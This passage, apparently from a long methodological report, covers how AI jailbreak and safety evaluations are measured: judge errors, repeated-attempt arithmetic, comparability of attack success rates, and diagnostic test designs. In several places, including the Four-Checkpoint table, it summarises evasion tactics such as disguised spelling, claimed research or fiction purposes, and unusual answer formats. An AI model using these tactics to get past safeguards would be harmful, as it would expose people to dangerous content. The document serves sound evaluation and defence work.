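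A saturated test can still separate weaker models and serve as an alarm, because a new model that failed it would need attention. But testers who want to compare the best models have to replace the items, which interrupts the trend. *AIR-BENCH Live* updated the prompts of a 2024 benchmark and scored the same models on both sets with the same judge. The average safety score fell by 0.06, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2's by 0.19. Without results on both sets, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of a harder test for a decline in the models' safety.

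### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also improve because a model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. Each model's value on this combination was its capabilities score, and these scores captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

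Finally, they correlated the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmark scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, they note that scores on the SAT and ACT math tests, two American exams that measure much the same skill, have a correlation of 81.5%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
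| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GCG | Resistance to optimised text | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to templates written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resistance to jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its score on these by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But scores on the jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability, so more capable models resisted slightly less well. With only 26 models, though, correlations of around −30% could easily be due to chance.

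Later work on newer models also finds a weak link, but in the other direction. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take risky actions as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's tests of the leading developers' safeguards, Davies reports that capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, a correlation of about 0.3. He attributes the large improvements to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers. These results suggest that jailbreak resistance does not automatically increase with capability, and that a jailbreak score is harder to raise by scaling alone than a TruthfulQA score.

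The link between safety scores and general capability can also depend on how testers calculate the safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their scores on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Using the same R-Judge answers, they found a correlation of 0.71 when they scored accuracy on safe and unsafe records together, but only 0.16 when they scored the safe records alone.

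R-Judge's main score, called F1, has a further problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

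Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust correlations from a few models. Among their first seven, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. Ren and colleagues' data are less fragile, but 26 models is still a small sample, especially since models from one company often resemble one another.

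### Several properties in one number

Averaging safety scores loses information because benchmarks do not all measure the same property. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm but came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted by an attacker. AgentHarm counts completed steps, so a small model may look safe partly because it cannot finish the task.

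Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a model's average of the two could stay the same while it became more truthful but less strict about refusing.

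Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, which both test refusals, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. Making a model stricter will often raise its score on the refusal tests and lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard, so the average may hardly change. A very strict model that refuses nurses' harmless requests could therefore have the same average score as a very lenient one that helps impostors.

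Stewart and colleagues found that even HarmBench alone measures several properties. They compared statistical models that rate each language model on one ability with one that rates it on three: refusing direct requests, refusing requests inside a longer scenario, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-ability model predicted held-back results better. Its log-loss, an error measure that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability model.

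The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. But after Stewart and colleagues removed these items, separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved the predictions slightly.

Mixing these abilities affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had different pass rates on 13 of the 398 items when compared at the same overall refusal ability. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on each of the three abilities separately, only one item still differed. Much of the apparent difference may therefore have come from combining the abilities, though they caution that separate matching can hide real differences between developers. The findings apply to HELM's way of scoring HarmBench, in which an answer passes only if two judge models both give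 it full marks.

### What averages are good for

Averages can still be useful. The invented models X and Y swapped ranks only because their developers used different mixes. A public benchmark with fixed tests and weights prevents that, even if the weights are debatable, and lets a developer see whether a new model scores better than the last one.

Averages are also less noisy than the individual topic rates. GPT-4o's rate of 28.13% for historical revisionism comes from 18 failures in 64 requests. Its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for the model's average over all 585 requests. A developer that reacted to every change in a single topic's rate would often be reacting to chance.

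When results are correlated, testers need few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered their three factors from three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the full set. For several individual benchmarks, about ten items were enough when a program chose each one based on the model's previous answers. Reporting three scores from short tests would therefore require fewer items than averaging over one long test, and would be more informative.

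Nonspecialists also need a result they can use. AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, turns thousands of answers into a grade. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson of MLCommons says the aim is grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

The paper *AILuminate* lists the twelve hazards that the benchmark covers, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that MLCommons combined and tuned a group of safety models to classify which answers violate the rules.

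Under the method for version 1.0, most grades depend on a comparison. MLCommons takes the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark and combines them into a reference model. If a system's share of violating answers is $v$ and the reference model's is $v_{\text{ref}}$, the grade depends on the ratio $v/v_{\text{ref}}$. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the scale:

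| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times |
| Good | From 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, equivalent to fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. The other grades can change when the reference changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives violating answers to 0.9% of prompts and the reference model to 2%. The ratio is 0.45, and the chatbot is "Very Good". If better small models later lower the reference rate to 0.5%, the ratio becomes 1.8 and the same chatbot is only "Fair". Updating the reference keeps the scale useful as models improve, but a buyer can't compare grades from different years without knowing the reference rate for each.

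MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so a buyer can see a weakness in one topic that the overall grade would not show. The grades do not show weaknesses by tactic or in long conversations, since MLCommons limits the benchmark to single messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" for standard use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. A buyer who expects users to argue with the chatbot would also need the jailbreak results.

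## How judges, repeated attempts and settings change the score

Listing failure rates by tactic and topic avoids the problems of averaging, but each rate still depends on how testers measured it. The same model can get a very different rate on the same requests if testers use another judge, allow more attempts or change a setting.

### Six judges on the same answers

Expert human judges are slow and expensive, so most studies use a program to decide which answers count as failures. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of these automated judges on answers that people had already labelled. The judges define success differently:

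- HarmBench's judge is a model trained to recognise whether an answer is an example of a given harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a general-purpose language model for one overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks whether the answer adds something of substance, stays relevant, and gives any of the requested information or at least expresses willingness to.
- StrongReject screens out refusals, then scores how specific and convincing the remaining answers are.
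- JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer, then decides whether they are complete enough.

Mu used two collections of answers. On 400 answers from four older models, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. The other collection is harder because it leaves out explicit refusals. It has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, and people labelled 73 of them successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages for three of the judges imply these counts:

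| Judge | Successes counted | False alarms | Successes missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | | | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge made three times as many mistakes as JADES but gave an attack success rate only 2.5 points higher, because the successful attacks it missed offset many of the failed attacks it counted as successes. Its 85.5% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every answer a failed attack would have scored 77.9%.

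The team that proposed JADES also built the larger collection, which might favour the team's idea of success. JADES's lead on the other collection, which JailMeter's developers built, is therefore better evidence. Mu also used the same language model for all five judges that need one. This makes the comparison of methods fairer, but the judges may perform differently with the models their developers chose.

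Judges can disagree far more than this. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two automated judges on the same answers from attacks on small open models. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, and HarmBench's judge flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. They also found that about 3% of the answers both judges had passed were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. If the 3% rate held for all the answers that both had passed, then both judges missed more harmful answers than either one correctly flagged.

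### How judge errors distort a rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate that a tester will measure on average:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true rate}) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

Suppose a model fails in 20 of 1,000 attempts, a true rate of 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures but also flags 49 of the 980 acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms.

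With this judge, a model that never failed would still have a measured failure rate of 5%. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%. As a model becomes safer, the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of its measured failure rate.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

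This corrects the measured 6.7% back to 2%. But when the true rate is low, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result a lot. If the specificity were 94%, the measured rate would be about 7.7%, and a tester who still assumed 95% would correct it to about 3.2%.

If the judge has the same error rates on treatment and control answers, the 5% false-alarm rate cancels out of the lift, and the measured lift is $0.90+0.95-1=0.85$ times the true lift. A true lift of 16 points would appear as 13.6.

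However, a judge's errors may differ between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models.

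Small gaps between models are hard to trust because the judge may make more errors on one model than on another. In Cisco's single-turn test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about half a point apart, and a half-point difference in the judge's false alarm rate between them could account for the whole gap. The same two models were 13.5 points apart in conversation, and the judge's errors would have to be much more uneven to explain that.

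### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier formula for seven attempts works for any number. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 8\%$, five attempts succeed at least once 34% of the time. This assumes that every request has the same 8% chance. Suppose instead that half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 16% of the time. The average is still 8%, but repeated attempts now achieve less:

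| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 8% of the time | Half succeed 16% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 34% | 29% |
| 20 | 81% | 48% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Two models can get the same score on a test with one attempt per request, even though an attacker who keeps retrying would eventually get one to comply with every request and the other with only half. The compliance rates in the PNAS study are also per attempt. A user who could retry would succeed more often, but how much more often depends on how compliance varied between substances and tactics.

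False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge has a specificity of 95%, a model that never fails has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five answers. Even a specificity of 99.9% gives a 63% chance in 1,000 answers. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if it keeps mislabeling the same kind of refusal. A judge that works well for single attempts may be too inaccurate for a test that counts only the worst of many answers.

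### Repeated attempts on real models

Even without an attacker, models do not always make the same decision about whether to answer a request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same type of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer) all 20 times.

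Most of those requests still got the same verdict nearly every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. The match was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Verdicts changed most often for copyright requests and least often for self-harm requests. Some of the changes came from the judge. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled, but since most answers were refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance.

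In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three automated attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 1,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. At least one attempt succeeded for between 72% and 100% of the requests, depending on the attack, model and judge.

The number of attempts also changed which attack looked strongest. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that made small random changes to the request did worse on the first attempt than one that added optimised text. The random changes were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the optimised text.

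Testers can rarely afford 1,000 attempts per request, so they try to predict the result from fewer. One method is to send each request 100 times and put its observed success rate into the formula above. Feng and colleagues found that this was wrong by 12 points on average. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time will probably produce no success in 100 attempts, so the method treats it as impossible, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000. They instead estimated how the chances of success vary across all the requests, which gives a curve of the form

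$$\text{success within } N \text{ attempts} \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, attack, judge and set of requests. This method was off by only 1.7 points on average. Biroli tested two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 attempts and found that a fixed $\alpha$ does not fit at such high numbers of attempts, so he proposed a curve whose exponent changes slowly. With stricter judging, up to 43 of his 400 requests never produced a harmful answer, so the judge can also affect whether a model seems to have a ceiling.

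Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommend sampling about three answers per request because most of the increase they saw came within the first three. But they stopped at five answers, used very small models and relied on simple rules to judge harm. In one of the tests by Feng and colleagues, success rose from 83.7% after 20 attempts to 93.3% after 50. Three answers may be enough for a routine check, but they do not show how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

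### Answers that are useful to an attacker

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot for the quiz answer and it replies, "Of course! You'll find it somewhere in the dinosaur hall." The chatbot has not refused, but the visitor still doesn't know the answer. A judge that looks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack, while StrongReject or JADES would probably give it a low score. The three-level rating in the PNAS study similarly distinguishes partial from full compliance.

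An answer can also be useless because the jailbreak makes the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it on five Claude models by adding 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Because each question has a known answer, they could compare a model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

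$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that needed only recall. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not rely on this loss of accuracy to argue that a model is safe.

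Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The others, which included role-play, reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku. Social manipulation leaves the request in ordinary language, so it would probably reduce performance only slightly too, though Zhu and colleagues did not test persuasion separately.

Multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough guide to usefulness, because a model may pick the right option and still be unable to guide someone through a long practical task. In a preliminary test, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 40% when it worked as an agent without its usual training to refuse. A success rate also can't show whether the attacker could have found the same information in a library.

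### The harmful answers behind a refusal

A single refusal doesn't show how close a model came to complying. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the harmful answers a model might have given instead.

Kapoor and colleagues followed at most the two likeliest next fragments of text at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible openings. A judge labelled each opening as harmful or safe, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones:

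$$H = \sum_{\text{harmful openings } y} P(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the request. They tested four small open models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. When each model always chose the likeliest fragment, all four had an attack success rate of 0%. But $H$ was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's perfect score therefore depended on a setting that many products do not use.

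Eight fragments are only a few words, so the judge has to guess from an opening whether the full answer would be harmful. To check these guesses, Kapoor and colleagues generated 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template per model, and had a different judge label them. Combinations with a higher $H$ tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73. $H$ is therefore informative, but it can't replace full answers. It also requires the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for closed models. They can still learn much of the same by sampling many answers at the temperature the product uses.

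### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. In their analogy with a medical trial, if 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old one survive for three, this does not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

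To define an attack's success rate, testers must specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about and in what proportions, and what the attacker can do. The proportions work like the weights in an aggregate score. What the attacker can do includes how many attempts are allowed, so success rates for one attempt and for the best of 100 estimate different quantities.

Some published comparisons of jailbreak methods give one method more attempts than another. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B and an established one on 31%. But the new method's score counted a request as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the established method had only one answer per request. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

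To test the effect of repetition alone, they then sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from another study without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts. The five-point gap means little because the judges were not identical. But a study that allows 50 attempts needs a control with 50 plain requests.

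The requests can also make a measurement invalid. The same 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A model that answered the other nine was therefore not necessarily unsafe.

Taken strictly, their standard would rule out most comparisons between published studies, and even within a study no judge makes exactly the same errors on every model. But the conditions are meant to be sufficient for a sound comparison, and one that doesn't meet them can still be informative if the gap is much larger than the likely errors. The argument also doesn't apply to red-teaming that only tests whether a failure is possible, since one confirmed example is enough to show that it is.

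### What a report must state

A reader can't tell whether two rates are comparable without knowing how the testers obtained them. A report should state at least six settings:

| Setting | What to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the date of the test | GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Reasoning | Whether it was on, and at what level | Reasoning roughly halved Grok 4.1 Fast's failures in conversation |
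| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, in full if possible | An instruction to re-check answers made Llama 3.3 70B much harder to mislead |
| Filters | Which filters on requests and answers were active | Filters alone gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live |
| Attempts | The number per request, whether the wording changed, and how many successes counted as a failure of the model | A rate of 8% per attempt can become 34% over five attempts |
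| Judge | Its definition of success and its error rates for each model and tactic | Two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers |

The list should also include temperature and maximum answer length, since both can change the rate. Testers should also keep every answer and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

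Results from a single set of settings may still be unrepresentative. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of two attack families in which the best configuration failed on some requests that succeeded under others. A developer who fixed only the failures behind the headline rate would leave the model vulnerable to those other requests. The paper therefore recommends also reporting how representative the headline rate is of all the variants tested and how many additional requests succeed under at least one other variant.

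A usable result for the museum's chatbot might read: "We tested version 2.1 on 5 October with reasoning off, the museum's usual instructions and no filters. It revealed the quiz answer in 12 of 100 trials. Each trial allowed five separate chats with the same wording and counted as a failure if any chat revealed the answer. A member of staff checked every reply."

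## Diagnostic tests that locate a weakness

A museum that knows its chatbot failed in 12 of 100 trials doesn't know what to fix. The failures might come from claims of authority, from one topic or from long conversations, and each would need a different remedy. A diagnostic test can distinguish these causes, but it takes far more conversations than measuring a single failure rate.

### Building the test

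The tester starts by defining each tactic in writing. For the museum, "claimed authority" might mean that the visitor claims a job or rank that would entitle them to the quiz answer. Giving a good reason without claiming a position would count as something else. If two people using these definitions sort the same messages differently, the results for each tactic will be hard to interpret.

Each tactic needs several wordings, some blunt and some subtle, preferably by different writers. If a test uses only one wording per tactic, as the PNAS study did, the results may apply only to that wording.

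Every wording then needs a matched control. If the message says the visitor runs the museum's education department, the control might say the visitor runs a bakery. The tester should also send the question alone, in case the control itself changes the answer. A baker might seem less entitled to the answer than someone who gives no job.

Next, the tester combines every tactic with every topic and conversation length. The topics might be the quiz answer, the staff rota and next year's unannounced exhibition, and each conversation might have one message or five. The control for a five-message conversation must also have five messages, because Jordan found that even a harmless opening question can change compliance.

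Finally, the tester adds the same cues to legitimate requests, such as a request for directions to the dinosaur hall. For an agent, the equivalent is a permitted task that uses the same tools as the prohibited one. Without these requests, a chatbot that refuses everyone who claims to be in a hurry would look well defended.

The result is a vulnerability profile. In this invented example, each rate comes from 400 conversations:

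| Tactic | Quiz answer revealed, control → cue | Lift (95% interval) | Directions given, control → cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | 20% → 34% | 14 points (8 to 20) | 96% → 97% |
| Flattery | 22% → 24% | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 96% → 96% |
| Urgency | 21% → 12% | −9 points (−14 to −4) | 95% → 78% |

If $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the rates for the control and the cue, and each comes from $n$ independent conversations, the interval is

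$$(p_t-p_c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)}{n}}.$$

The museum should work on claims of authority first. Flattery may have no effect, but a lift of 8 points is also consistent with the data. Urgency makes the chatbot guard the quiz better, but also makes it turn away many hurried visitors who only want directions. The average lift of about 2 points would, alone, have suggested that the museum had nothing to fix.

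### How many conversations it takes

The number of conversations depends mostly on the smallest lift the tester wants to detect. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the cue has no effect, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lift if it is real. Each arm (the treatment or the control) then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)\right]}{(p_t-p_c)^2}$$

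conversations. For a rise from 35% to 45%, this gives about 370. Seven tactics with their controls make 14 arms:

| Control rate | Rate with the cue | Conversations per arm | Total for seven tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | 93 | 1,300 |
| 35% | 45% | 370 | 5,200 |
| 35% | 40% | 1,470 | 20,600 |

These totals are for one model, one topic and one conversation length. With six topics and two lengths, the test for a 10-point lift needs about 62,000 conversations. That is feasible for a large developer, since the PNAS study ran 126,000, but a museum would have to use fewer topics or test only for a larger lift.

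Detecting that a cue raises compliance takes fewer conversations than measuring the increase precisely. With 370 conversations per arm, a measured increase of 10 percentage points has a confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The tester can be fairly confident that the cue raises compliance, but can't tell whether its effect is minor or serious.

A small test can't show that a model is safe either. If a chatbot never fails in 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 14%, because a chatbot with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 20:

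$$(1-0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05.$$

To put the same upper limit at 1%, the tester needs about 300 trials without a failure.

These calculations assume that every conversation adds independent information. Repeating one wording many times mainly shows how the model reacts to that wording. If each of several wordings runs $m$ times, and differences between wordings account for a share $\rho$ of the variation, $n$ conversations are worth only about

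$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.1. Five wordings repeated 74 times each are then worth about 45 independent conversations, while 74 wordings repeated five times are worth about 264. Both designs use 370 conversations, so a tester who wants to learn about a tactic in general should write more wordings. Comparing each wording with its own control recovers some precision, because anything that affects both messages equally cancels out.

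### Small groups and many comparisons

A detailed profile can miss a serious weakness because each topic gets few conversations. If the tester divides 370 conversations per arm among six topics, each topic gets about 62 per arm, which is enough to reliably detect only lifts of about 25 points or more.

The other problem is false alarms. If none of seven tactics has any effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will appear to work. If the tester checks each tactic on six topics, about two of the 42 combinations will appear to work by chance.

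The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With seven tactics, detecting a 10-point lift then takes about 590 conversations per arm instead of 370, or about 8,300 in total. Correcting for all 42 combinations would require even more conversations, so a tester can instead name the seven main comparisons in advance and treat any surprising combination as something to test further. For example, if claimed authority seems to work unusually well on questions about the rota, the tester can run new conversations on just that combination to check the result.

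A multilevel statistical model can help with both problems by estimating all the combinations together and pulling extreme results from small groups towards the average. This prevents many false alarms, but it can make a real, isolated weakness look smaller, so high-risk topics still need enough conversations of their own.

### Tactics that overlap

People rarely use one tactic at a time. Someone who claims to be the museum's director may also be in a hurry and praise the chatbot. A profile that measures each tactic separately could underestimate their combined effect, or overestimate it if the combination makes the model suspicious.

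Testers can measure the combination directly with four conditions, as in this invented case:

| | No urgency | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No claim of authority | 20% | 25% |
| Claim of authority | 30% | 50% |

Authority alone adds 10 points and urgency alone adds 5, but together they add 30. The extra 15 points are the interaction between the tactics, which a profile listing only their separate effects would omit.

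Detecting an interaction between two tactics takes roughly four times as many conversations as detecting a single lift of the same size, and seven tactics make 21 pairs. A tester can limit the work by studying the pairs that appear most often in real conversations. The tester still needs the separate tests to know which part of the director's message to defend against.

### The Four-Checkpoint Framework

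A developer may also want to know which part of a model's defences failed. To find out, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, treat the defences as a series of four checkpoints. Each one checks either the request or the answer for either harmful wording or harmful intent.

| Checkpoint | What it should catch | Techniques meant to evade it |
|---|---|---|
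| 1. Input, literal | Harmful words and character patterns in the request | Altered spelling, split text, euphemism |
| 2. Input, intent | A harmful purpose behind the request | Claimed research, prevention, fiction or forensic purposes |
| 3. Output, literal | Harmful terms in the answer | Three unusual answer formats |
| 4. Output, intent | An answer that could enable harm, however it is presented | Questions about detection, evidence or history |

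The techniques for checkpoint 2 are the closest to social manipulation, since several rely on a claimed role or a respectable purpose.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju chose 81 harmful requests from four public benchmarks and applied the 13 techniques to nearly all of them. They sent both the original and modified requests to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model received 1,104 single messages. A judge model graded each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance, and the weighted success rate is the average grade divided by 3. In the table, "full" is the share of answers with a grade of 3.

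| Target | GPT-5, full / weighted | Claude Sonnet 4, full / weighted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Checkpoint 1 | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Disguising the words of a request achieved little. Altered spelling and split text did slightly worse than the plain request on all three models, apparently because the models detected the disguise. Claiming a purpose for the request was much more effective, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. On Claude, it raised the weighted rate by 38 points but full compliance by only 1 point, so almost all of the increase came from incomplete answers.

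Across all tests, the weighted rate was 52.7% and the full-compliance rate was 22.6%. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the usual binary measure misses more than half of the vulnerability. Partial answers matter, but the weighted rate is not the share of attacks that succeeded, because it counts three answers that each leak a few details as equal to one complete answer. An attacker might get nothing useful from those three.

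The checkpoint labels don't show which defence failed. Like those for checkpoint 2, the prompts for checkpoints 3 and 4 claim a legitimate purpose, so GPT-5's 87% at checkpoint 3 combines the effects of the claimed purpose and the answer format. A test with four conditions, like the one for authority and urgency, would separate the two effects.

Results also differ widely within a single checkpoint. On Claude, the weighted rates for the three answer formats were 24%, 54% and 74%. If all three formats tested the same check on the wording of answers, their rates would probably be more similar.

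Another problem is that some of the 78% to 82% counted as leakage at checkpoint 4 may be appropriate help. The techniques there use questions that a model should often answer, such as how to detect a crime. The test included no legitimate requests for comparison, and the judge saw only the category of harm, not the original request.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call the series of checkpoints "a useful abstraction" and acknowledge that safety training affects every stage at once. A developer would have to run the same prompts with an output check on and off to show that the check had failed. Outsiders who can only send messages to a model can't do this. The labels therefore sort the attacks by what their designers meant them to evade.

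The framework can still reveal differences that an overall score hides. Claude had the lowest overall weighted rate and Gemini the highest, but the paper's table shows that GPT-5 did worse than Gemini at checkpoints 3 and 4. This contradicts the paper's statement that the overall ranking holds at every checkpoint.

The test sent each prompt only once. To check whether this was enough, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated 309 combinations of request, technique and model ten times each. About half got the same grade every time, and 92% stayed within one grade. That is probably stable enough for averages over many requests, but one grade is a third of the scale, so a single answer is weak evidence about any one combination.

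### Security Cube

The survey *SoK* introduces a broader framework, Security Cube, which scores attacks, defences and judges separately. For attacks, it measures:

- the success rate
- stability, or how consistent the results are when the attack is repeated
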